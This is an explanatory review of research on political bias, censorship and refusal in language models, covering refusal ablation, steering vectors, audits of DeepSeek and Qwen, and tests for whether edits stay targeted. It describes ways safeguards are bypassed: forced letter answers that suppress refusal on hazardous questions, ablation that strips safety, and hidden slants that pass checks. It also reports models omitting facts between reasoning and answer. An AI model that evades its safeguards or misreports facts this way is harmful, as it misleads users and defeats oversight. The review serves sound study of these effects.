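The instruct model's average score is another reason to be careful with this direction. Tam judged the model's text neutral, but its average score of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet's score of 0.080. She traces 0.114 of the model's score to a constant in the autoencoder, which she interprets as the average position of the tweets. If the figures are on the same scale, that can't fully explain the constant, because the average over both parties can't be higher than the Republican average. More than half of the rest of the score comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points and cited statistics,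 a style that was more common in Republican tweets. A model could therefore score as more Republican after learning to write in lists, even if its politics hadn't changed.

### Missing features or unused ones?

Llama may have political features that it doesn't use. Tam's results fit this explanation better than Kabir's, which is that Llama lacks those features. Using one autoencoder for both versions, she found that the 84 prompts activated 706 different features in the base model and 244 in the instruct model. A low count in an instruct model can therefore result from its later training or the prompt format, and doesn't prove that pretraining left it with little political knowledge. The base model also readily wrote partisan text for both sides.

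However, Tam didn't test whether a model could answer as a conservative when told to, which was the ability that interested Kabir. Her instruct model gave balanced answers instead of refusing. A model that does this could still produce Kabir's null responses, because those could include answers that discussed both sides.

Training doesn't always make a model more politically balanced. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined OLMo 3, a model family whose complete training data is available for every stage. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions. On five of eight policy issues, the first set of post-training data expressed stronger political stances than the pretraining data. The correlation between stance in the data and stance in the model was 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after the first post-training stage, so post-training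 mostly reinforced an existing lean. However, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that instruction tuning reversed the lean of some Llama models on certain questions, including one about state security.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that base models are often fairly neutral and instruct models are further left. This seems to contradict Tam, who found partisan text in the base model and balance in the instruct model. Both could be right, because strong left-wing and right-wing opinions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a base model scores −8, +8, −6 and +6 on four issues, where negative numbers are left-wing, and the instruct model scores −2 on all four. Training has moved the average left, from 0 to −2, but made the model much less partisan on each issue.

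The same summary describes a similar pattern in social bias. Instruct models often show less bias when a prompt names a person's race or gender, but implicit bias may persist. One study found little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race openly but substantial prejudice when it was written in African American English, especially in models trained on human feedback. Training seems to have changed how models respond to obvious cues more than it changed their underlying associations.

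### Official framing without refusal

Tam's instruct model avoided taking sides. Training can also produce a model that answers readily and always takes the same side, as Frank found by asking models about subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Human reviewers classified the Chinese-language answers of four models:

| Model | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
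|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

On the same prompts, Qwen mostly repeated the government's position, DeepSeek did the same with more factual errors, GLM usually gave the facts, and Microsoft's Phi mostly avoided the question. The rows don't add up to 100% because an answer could belong to several categories.

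Each model gave 32 answers, but half came from a control experiment that ablated an unrelated direction and left the amount of official framing unchanged. The sample is therefore closer to 16 prompts per model. The reviewers agreed well on official framing and perfectly on refusal, but only modestly on evasion. Frank also counted refusals automatically and found four by Phi on 16 prompts, where the reviewers found none, so whether Phi's answers are classed as refusals or evasions depends partly on how they are counted.

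Frank then used the automated count of refusals and an AI judge to compare three generations of Qwen. The framing scores run from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points) and leave out refusals:

| Model | Released | Prompts refused | Average framing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
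| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose and then disappeared, while official framing increased until it reached the top of the scale. The trend in refusals is weak evidence by itself. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse, a difference of at least four refusals would still occur about one time in eight. Also, two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short, scripted replies that the judge considered similar to refusals. Frank found elsewhere that small samples can mislead. With eight prompts, the model Kimi-K2 seemed to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than comparable questions about other countries, but with 32 prompts the gap was 9 points.

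The judge also tends to label answers as politically framed when people don't. It labelled 43 of 96 answers from edited models as evasive in line with the Party, and the human reviewer agreed on only 14 of those. But the judge scored every model about 1 on comparable questions about Western events, so its bias can't explain scores near 5 on China.

Refusal rates poorly predicted how models framed their other answers. Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B each refused four of the 16 prompts, but their framing scores on the rest averaged 1.83 and 4.83. Those models differ in almost every respect, whereas Frank describes two Zhipu models, GLM-4-9B and GLM-Z1-9B, as having the same architecture but different post-training. The Zhipu models refused three and four prompts, respectively, and their framing scores were 1.08 and 3.75. GLM-Z1 had given detailed, accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, so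 a lack of knowledge evidently doesn't explain why it omitted or slanted facts in Chinese. Post-training can apparently change a model's slant a great deal while its refusal rate stays about the same.

### Two audits of DeepSeek

Larger audits of DeepSeek-R1 also found that refusals were a small part of its censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one through DeepSeek's online service, and compared the model's reasoning with its final answer.

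R1 returned an error or an empty reply for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), it discussed the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's keywords in its answer. Most of these topics involved criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. R1 had clearly recognised the topics, so the omission arose between its reasoning and its answer.

The researchers found no such omissions on 20 topics unrelated to China, but that sample is small. Even if R1 made omissions on ordinary topics at the same 11% rate, a sample of 20 would contain none about one time in ten. A more convincing contrast is within the sensitive topics, where the 37 on technology, science, the environment and rural issues produced neither refusals nor omissions.

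Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler changes by giving R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treating its reply as the answer R1 should have written. R1's actual answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "objective", and more often included "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. This is weaker evidence of censorship, because two models can use different words for reasons unrelated to politics.

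Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied R1's censorship in English. They collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but that none of three other models flagged as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and explicitly refused the other 2.7%. It skipped its reasoning in both cases, as the smaller DeepSeek models usually did when Cyberey and Evans asked them about sensitive politics. These percentages don't show how often R1 censors political questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered censorship.

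The filtering for harmful prompts also matters. Naseh and colleagues first tried an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many were harmful requests on a Chinese theme. A political refusal direction estimated from that collection could partly track harm, which would make its overlap with safety refusal look larger than it is.

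### Refusal in English, deflection in Chinese

Changing the language of a request can also replace an explicit refusal with another kind of response. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, published in September 2026, tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) on 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some were for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people, either for or against the government. The researchers set each request in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

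In English, the models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set abroad. For example, Kimi gave a plan for organising a petition in Canada, but declined to give one for a Chinese city and recommended official channels.

The gap in explicit refusals between China and foreign countries was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. Part of the reason is that the models deflected more often in Chinese, 23% of the time against 2% in English. When deflecting, they didn't explicitly refuse, but directed users to official channels or qualified their help so heavily that it was of little use. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English. The Chinese figures are preliminary because AI reviewers classified the answers and the researchers had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

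The English results also show that asking for help with organising people raised refusals more than opposing the government did, by an average of 27 percentage points compared with 15. The models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, but only 42% of requests to express criticism of one. A direction estimated from such refusals might therefore represent collective action more than a pro-government stance.

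The models often refused mild criticism even though they could distinguish it from organising. When the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four completed the task without refusing and correctly labelled critical opinions as non-mobilising 95% of the time.

### Forced choices and open questions

The format of a question can change the stance a researcher measures and whether the model refuses. On the Political Compass Test, every model tested in *The Hidden Bias* (2025) scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *The Neutral Mask* reports no such lean in Llama's open-ended answers. Tam suggests that the tests create the lean by not allowing balanced answers. A model that would normally list arguments for and against regulating corporations has to agree or disagree, and its default choice may happen to be the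 one the test counts as left-wing.

This is plausible, but Tam didn't give her models a forced-choice test, so she can't show that the same model leans left in forced choices but not in open answers. She also reports no independent ratings of how balanced the open answers were. Even if she is right, a model that consistently picks the left-wing option in forced choices has a political tendency, which would affect users who ask for a short answer or let the model make decisions for them.

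Forcing a model to choose an answer can also suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asking each question both as multiple choice and without the options. Both models refused some of the open questions but almost never refused when they had to choose a letter. Their multiple-choice answers were about as accurate on the questions they had refused in open form as on the rest.

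The researchers traced the effect to the instruction to reply with only a letter. They measured refusal in Llama by the probability that its reply would begin with "I", because 99.5% of its refusals began that way and only 1.7% of its other replies did. On questions that Llama usually refused to answer in open-ended form, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without further instructions. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05.

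The instruction also changed the activations. For the same questions, the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and below 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing in Llama, although most of the suppression remained with those ten heads disabled. In Qwen3-8B, the activations changed only weakly, and disabling the heads did not restore refusal.

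None of these questions was political, but Ko's results follow the same pattern. The original Qwen model refused most open questions about the 1989 crackdown but answered when Ko asked for a yes or no. A forced-choice test can therefore measure the stance of a model that would refuse the open question. It can't show how much difference a user would notice after an edit, because the format already removes most refusals.

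The effect isn't universal, even in Llama-3.1-8B. When Kabir told the model to answer as a conservative and required an answer of A or B, it often gave neither. Researchers who measure stance with forced choices therefore need to count refusals and ask the same questions in open-ended form before and after any edit.

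## Can one value be edited without moving the others?

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan but to stay the same in every other way. No test can cover every other way, so the developer has to list the behaviours to protect and decide how much change to tolerate in each. An edit is targeted if it meets two conditions:

size of the change in the target behaviour ≥ t

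size of the change in protected behaviour k ≤ εₖ, for every k on the list

Here t is the smallest change worth making, and εₖ is the most the developer will accept in behaviour k.

Whether an edit counts as targeted depends on the list of things it must leave unchanged. The best edit by García-Ferrero and colleagues did not change refusals of harmful requests, so it was targeted if the list contains only those. But it lowered the model's score on the engineering exam by nine points, so it failed if the list also includes that exam and allows a drop of at most five points.

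### Removing overlap from an edit vector

Before making an edit, a developer can remove the part of the edit vector v that lies along a protected direction p̂:

v′ = v − (v·p̂)p̂

This applies the directional ablation formula to the edit instead of the activations. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and p̂ = (1, 0), then v′ = (0, 0.8), and adding v′ doesn't change the activations' component along p̂ at that layer.

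With several protected directions, removing them one at a time can fail, because subtracting the second may put back some of the first. Frank removed them together, with a procedure adapted from García-Ferrero and colleagues. For each of five abilities (mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety), Frank ran eight prompts and kept two directions, the average activation and the line along which the eight activations varied most. These ten directions form the columns of a matrix A. Then:

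w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀv

v_clean = v − Aw

Each entry of w sets how much of one protected direction to subtract from v. If λ is zero, the formula removes the part of v that is a combination of the protected directions. A positive λ makes this a ridge regression, which subtracts less when two protected directions are nearly the same.

For example, take two estimates of one ability, (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0), and an edit vector (0.3, 0.9, 0.3). Both estimates point almost entirely along the first axis, and the small difference on the second may be noise. These are the results:

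| λ | Cleaned edit vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0.30) |
| 0.01 | (0.001, 0.30, 0.30) |
| 0.1 | (0.014, 0.75, 0.30) |

When λ is zero, the formula preserves the noise as much as the ability and removes most of the edit. Larger values keep more of the edit but let it overlap slightly with the ability.

Frank set λ to 0.01 and then subtracted the remaining overlap. If the subtraction removes all of the overlap, the result is the same as with λ at zero, because the ridge step changes only the part of v that is a combination of the protected directions.

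Cleaning reduced the overlap from about 7% to nearly zero. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the one model where Frank logged both versions at every layer, the cleaned and uncleaned vectors gave identical refusal rates. Frank takes this as a sign that the political direction hardly overlapped with the protected abilities. But the comparison covers political refusals, which the cleaning was not meant to protect. Mathematics or coding scores for both vectors would show whether the cleaning protected those abilities.

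### Why a clean vector can still have side effects

Cleaning protects only the abilities the developer thought to measure. Frank's list didn't include historical knowledge, and Qwen3-8B still described the wrong events after the cleaned edit. Eight prompts per ability is also a small sample, given that Frank's safety direction, built from eight pairs, was badly misleading in three models.

The training examples may not allow a clean separation. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) made steering vectors perpendicular before combining them, which reduced interference but didn't eliminate it. Few of the examples for warmth and sycophancy were warm without also being sycophantic, although the designers had meant each example to show one trait. Political text could pose the same problem if nearly all the examples of one position are also angry.

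Cleaning also removes only linear overlap, and only at the layer where the developer measures it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* with models they had trained on documents about invented characters. Each character had two unrelated habits. For example, a character called Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. Steering a trained model towards the rubber-duck style also made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of its answers. The same model without that training never did so.

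Hahm and colleagues then projected the direction for discouraging friendships out of the steering vector. The habit still appeared in up to 60% of answers. For the other two characters, the figure went from 60% to 70% and from 90% to 80%. These are the highest rates across many layers and steering strengths, each measured on about ten questions, so a ten-point difference means little. But the projection clearly did not stop the second habit. Possibly, later layers detect the character from one habit and produce the other.

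In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering one trait also changed others, even though the vectors for the five traits, including autonomy and persistence, had cosine similarities of at most 0.086 with one another.

Some results are more encouraging. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous also changed its carelessness, but only 18% as much as its nervousness, and counts this as targeted. Whether 18% is acceptable depends on which other behavior changes. At that ratio, an edit that cut political refusals by 68 points would also cut refusals of harmful requests by about 12 points.

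An alternative to naming the protected directions is to protect all of them according to how much the model uses them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving an activation h to a new value x as:

damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The matrix Σ comes from the model's activations on a sample of text. A change counts as more damaging under Σ along directions where those activations are usually large. The method searches for the activation that does the least damage while having the right length and the required component along the target direction. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between average damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks.

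This needs no list, but the choice of text determines how much weight each direction gets. Ordinary web pages rarely lead a model to refuse a harmful request, so the directions involved in refusal may get little weight. A developer worried about safety would need to include harmful requests in the sample or give chosen features extra weight, as Nguyen and colleagues allow.

### Readable but hard to steer

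Ko ran three experiments that tried to edit a model's position on Taiwan. Two applied steering vectors to the refusal-ablated version of NVIDIA's Bolt, and one gave the refusal-ablated Qwen a system prompt. The table gives Index S before and after each edit. Higher scores are closer to the position of Taiwan's government. Ko used eight pairs of statements in each steering experiment and tested the system prompt on the 16 original sovereignty pairs.

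| Intervention | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script vector, six times the normal shift (Bolt) | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.80 → 0.83 |
| Stance vector (Bolt) | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.79 → 0.84 |
| Stance vector, reversed (Bolt) | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| System prompt (Qwen) | 0.20 → 0.97 | −0.15 → 0.95 | 0.20 → 0.93 |

Ko tried to close the gap between Traditional and Simplified Chinese with a script vector. To build it, Ko averaged the difference in activations between the two versions of each prompt, then projected out the same difference for statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, aiming to keep the part specific to Taiwan. On statements not used to build it, the vector separated the two scripts by between 1.0 and 2.6 standard deviations at every recorded layer from 20 to 80.

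Adding the vector to the activations had almost no effect at ordinary strengths. No setting changed the score in Simplified Chinese by more than 0.03 or the gap between scripts by more than 0.02. At 100 times the normal shift, the model failed on every topic, including the control countries, so the software was applying the vector. The published results include nothing between 6 and 100 times the normal shift, and Ko didn't try ablating the direction or retraining the model.

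To build the stance vector, Ko gave the model statements from both sides, each followed by the answer that supports either Taiwan's position or Beijing's. Supporting Taiwan's position means saying yes to Taiwan's statements and no to Beijing's, so a general tendency to say yes cancels out. The vector is the average difference in activations over 144 such pairs of prompts.

Ko chose the layer and strength using a rule written down before the first steered run. A setting qualified only if it changed scores on the control countries by no more than 0.02 and raised agreement with Beijing's statements by no more than 0.03 in any script. Six of the eight settings exceeded the limit on agreement. One of them raised Index S nearly as much as the chosen setting did, but it also raised agreement with Beijing's statements in Simplified Chinese from 0.23 to 0.32.

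On eight new pairs of statements, the chosen setting raised Index S by 0.05 in Traditional Chinese, 0.06 in Simplified Chinese and 0.04 in English. The English interval (−0.01 to 0.08) includes zero. The gap between the two Chinese scripts hardly changed. When Ko asked in Simplified Chinese whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the PRC, the steered model still began its answer with "Yes".

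Ko built the vector only from statements about sovereignty, yet it also raised scores on the 1989 crackdown by 0.05 to 0.09, an effect at least as large as the one on its target. Ko would probably welcome the change, but a developer who had listed 1989 as a protected topic would have to count it as a side effect.

Reversing the vector lowered the scores on Taiwan by 0.07 to 0.11, and doubling the reversed strength lowered them by 0.18 to 0.21. Ko concludes that it is easier to push the model away from Taiwan's position than towards it, but notes that the high starting scores left limited room to rise. The average score for the control countries fell about as much, from 0.96 to 0.88 and then to 0.76, so the reversed vector may have made the model worse at judging statements in general without pulling it towards Beijing in particular.

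The system prompt had a much larger effect. Its four sentences told Qwen that the user was in Taiwan, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state outside PRC jurisdiction, that it could explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact, and which language to use. The gap between the two Chinese scripts fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and scores on 1989 rose to between 0.82 and 0.90 even though the prompt didn't mention that year.

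As Ko points out, the prompt contains the answers to many of the questions, so the result shows how readily Qwen follows instructions rather than what it would say unprompted. A prompt for the other side might work just as well. Ko didn't steer Qwen or give Bolt the prompt, so the table doesn't compare the two methods on the same model. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found, in experiments on personality, that explicit cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors.

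The stance vector separated its two groups by 1.1 to 2.4 standard deviations, and the script vector did about as well, but only the stance vector had much effect on the answers. Being able to read information at one place in the model doesn't show that the answer depends on it there. Ko suggests that the script gap comes from many passages of training text. If so, there may be no single direction that carries it.

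### When steering vectors fail

Researchers had found steering vectors unreliable well before anyone applied them to the topic of Taiwan. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that a vector could work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many individual prompts. Some behaviours did not respond to steering at all. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the causes in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

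Each pair of contrasting training examples gives a difference in activations. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative examples lay further apart along the resulting vector. Braun argues that when both agreement and separation are low, the behaviour probably isn't close to a straight line in the activations, so a single vector approximates it poorly.

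A developer can calculate both numbers before editing. Ko's script vector separated the scripts well and still failed, so a high value for the second number, separation, may be necessary but not enough.

The vector that works isn't unique either. Braun estimated vectors from seven kinds of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and compared the results over 100 test prompts. It treats the average difference as negligible, at about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model.

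This weakens any claim about the angle between refusal and stance. Suppose a stance vector has a cosine of 0.30 with the refusal direction. Adding a random perpendicular vector of equal length would reduce the cosine to about 0.21, yet the new vector might steer just as well.

### Looking for side effects

Researchers can use persona vectors to check an edit for unintended changes. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers prompts that bring out a character trait and when it answers prompts that bring out the opposite. Researchers with vectors for many traits can compare readings before and after an edit. An edit meant to change a model's view of Taiwan might also raise the reading for flattery or for making things up. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* supports this use, since its vectors were better at detecting traits than at controlling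 them.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit 53 traits in two models. In one model, steering raised the average score for hyperbole by 42 points and for impoliteness by 41. Inventing facts was also among the most responsive traits. Steering slightly lowered the score for respectfulness, which the model already showed without it. An audit should therefore include undesirable traits that the model rarely shows, since their scores have the most room to rise.

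Ong and colleagues went further and tried to predict side effects without making the edit. They trained a probe rⱼ for each behaviour on ordinary text. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts activations in a later layer from those in the layer where the edit takes place. For an edit along v, the prediction for behaviour j is:

predicted side effect = (Wv)·rⱼ

For the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace testing. There are also many side effects to check, since steering one behaviour changed an average of between 22 and 33 of the other 66 in the three models tested.

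Editing another value can change a model's political answers. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) edited three models to reduce refusal, false statements or social bias, and checked each edit on 18 sets of questions. One set contains opposing left-wing and right-wing opinions and measures how often the model agrees with the left. The effect of edits against false statements ranged from a 25% shift to the right to a 28% shift to the left. Edits meant to stop models from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B left and Llama-3.1-8B right.

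The study also tested whether ablating refusal moved political answers left or right. Its edits changed activations temporarily, so the models it tested were not the refusal-ablated ones that people download. Ablation substantially changed everything that Siu and colleagues measured except performance on a test of expert-level reasoning. Across all the edits, political views moved both left and right and varied unusually widely between models, so a result from one model does not reliably predict the result from another.

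Applying an edit only to relevant prompts can reduce its side effects. One method steers the model only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts the edit was meant for. For refusal, this worked as well as the strongest unrestricted edit, with fewer side effects. But after being steered this way to stop contradicting a supplied text, Llama-3.1-8B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused. For social bias, the relevant prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the method steered too often. Political questions might be just as hard to distinguish.

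### Editing by training

A developer can also change a value without finding a direction, by training the model on examples of the behaviour it should show. This training has side effects too. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic, and that training one to write insecure code made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming.

Their own experiments show how such links can form. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,000 documents about one of their invented characters, which had two habits, mixed with ordinary web text. Neither habit appeared in the models' answers. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the habits, and the other appeared in 23 to 93% of answers. For example, a model that learned to take an interest in quantum mechanics began to say it wanted to subjugate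 humanity, as one of the characters does. Models trained on the questions and answers without the documents showed only the habit in the examples.

Training on a similar habit, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, brought out the hidden habit in at most 10% of answers. Links could also form a chain. When one set of documents paired habits A and B and another paired B and C, training on A produced C in 64 to 100% of answers, although no document mentioned A and C together.

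Political opinions are also correlated. People who write in favour of lower taxes, for example, often hold predictable views on gun ownership, and a model could learn this association from ordinary text. Training the model to shift its position on taxes might then also shift its position on guns. This is a guess, because these experiments used invented characters and documents that stated the link directly. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with the far larger and more varied text used in pretraining.

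Training the model against the second habit beforehand reduced that habit to zero and left the first intact. But this required knowing which habit to look for, as cleaning an edit vector does. An easy way to search is to ask for the first habit in a system prompt, which alone brought out the second in 45 to 56% of answers.

Ko thinks the lasting remedy for the gap between scripts is to train models on more Traditional Chinese text from Taiwan. Nobody has tested whether this would close the gap or only raise the scores in Traditional Chinese.

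### A test for targeted edits

A developer needs at least five measurements to justify calling an edit targeted, whether the edit is made through steering, changes to the weights or further training.

| Measurement | What to ask | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Several hundred requests unrelated to politics | Weaker safeguards |
| Political refusal | Harmless questions on sensitive subjects, counting refusals, deflections and broken outputs separately | Censorship that has changed form, or damage that looks like openness |
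| Paired stance items | Opposed statements in every relevant language, as forced choices and open questions | A change of position, as distinct from saying yes more often |
| Control topics | Matching questions about other countries, and everyday questions | Effects beyond the target |
| Factual knowledge | Dates and events, including those on the edited subject | Lost or distorted knowledge |

The developer takes all five from the original model and from four edited versions. One has refusal removed, two have their political stance moved towards opposite sides, and one has an edit of the same size along a random direction. Moving stance both ways shows whether the effect on refusal depends on the direction of the move.

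The developer should choose the layer and strength on one set of questions, using a rule written in advance, as Ko did, and report results on another set. The limits should also be written in advance, and the samples must be large enough to show whether a change stays within them. Removing refusal from Bolt changed its Index S in Traditional Chinese by 0.05, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.10. If the limit were 0.05, the test would be inconclusive, because the true change could be anywhere from about zero to twice the limit.

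Testing whether an edited model is still safe requires larger samples than most of these studies used. If the model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, its true rate of compliance could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. If it refuses all of 300, the upper limit falls to 1%, which may still be too high for a model that answers millions of questions.

The change in each measurement should be reported separately. Siu and colleagues combine side effects by squaring each change, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The combined figure is useful for ranking methods but can hide a serious failure. If refusal of harmful requests falls by 30 points and nine other measurements don't change, the combined figure is only 9.5.

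No study has completed this test for refusal and political stance. Siu and colleagues measured politics after removing refusal but did not steer politics. García-Ferrero and colleagues edited political refusal and measured safety, but counted official framing as a kind of refusal. Ko measured paired stance items after a stance edit, but used a model whose refusal direction had already been removed, so the experiment could not show whether the edit weakens refusal.

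### Who benefits from precise edits

Someone who asks a model about Tiananmen in 1989 and gets a refusal or an official slogan has good reason to want that changed without making the model willing to help with fraud. An imprecise edit could cause both changes, and most of the edits García-Ferrero's team tried were imprecise. People who download a refusal-ablated model to escape political censorship also lose the safeguards, because ablation is designed to remove them.

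Ko raises the opposite concern, that anyone who has a model's weights can shift its stance. Building the stance vector took only 144 pairs of prompts, and changing its sign reverses it. So far the effect is small, and a strong reversed edit would be detectable because it would also damage results for the control countries. A better method that changed only the model's position on Taiwan would avoid that damage, and the edited model would pass all the usual checks of general ability.

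Ong and colleagues think their forecasts of side effects give an attacker little extra power, because anyone who can steer a model already has its weights. Someone without the weights can still tilt a model's answers with a system prompt, as Ko's example shows. But a prompt affects only the service that uses it, while everyone who downloads an edited model gets its slant.

Comparing an edited file with the original, as Ko did, offers limited protection. Ko points out that someone could retrain the same matrices for another purpose and pass the same check. To find a hidden slant, users would have to question the model on the subject, in the language and script they intend to use.
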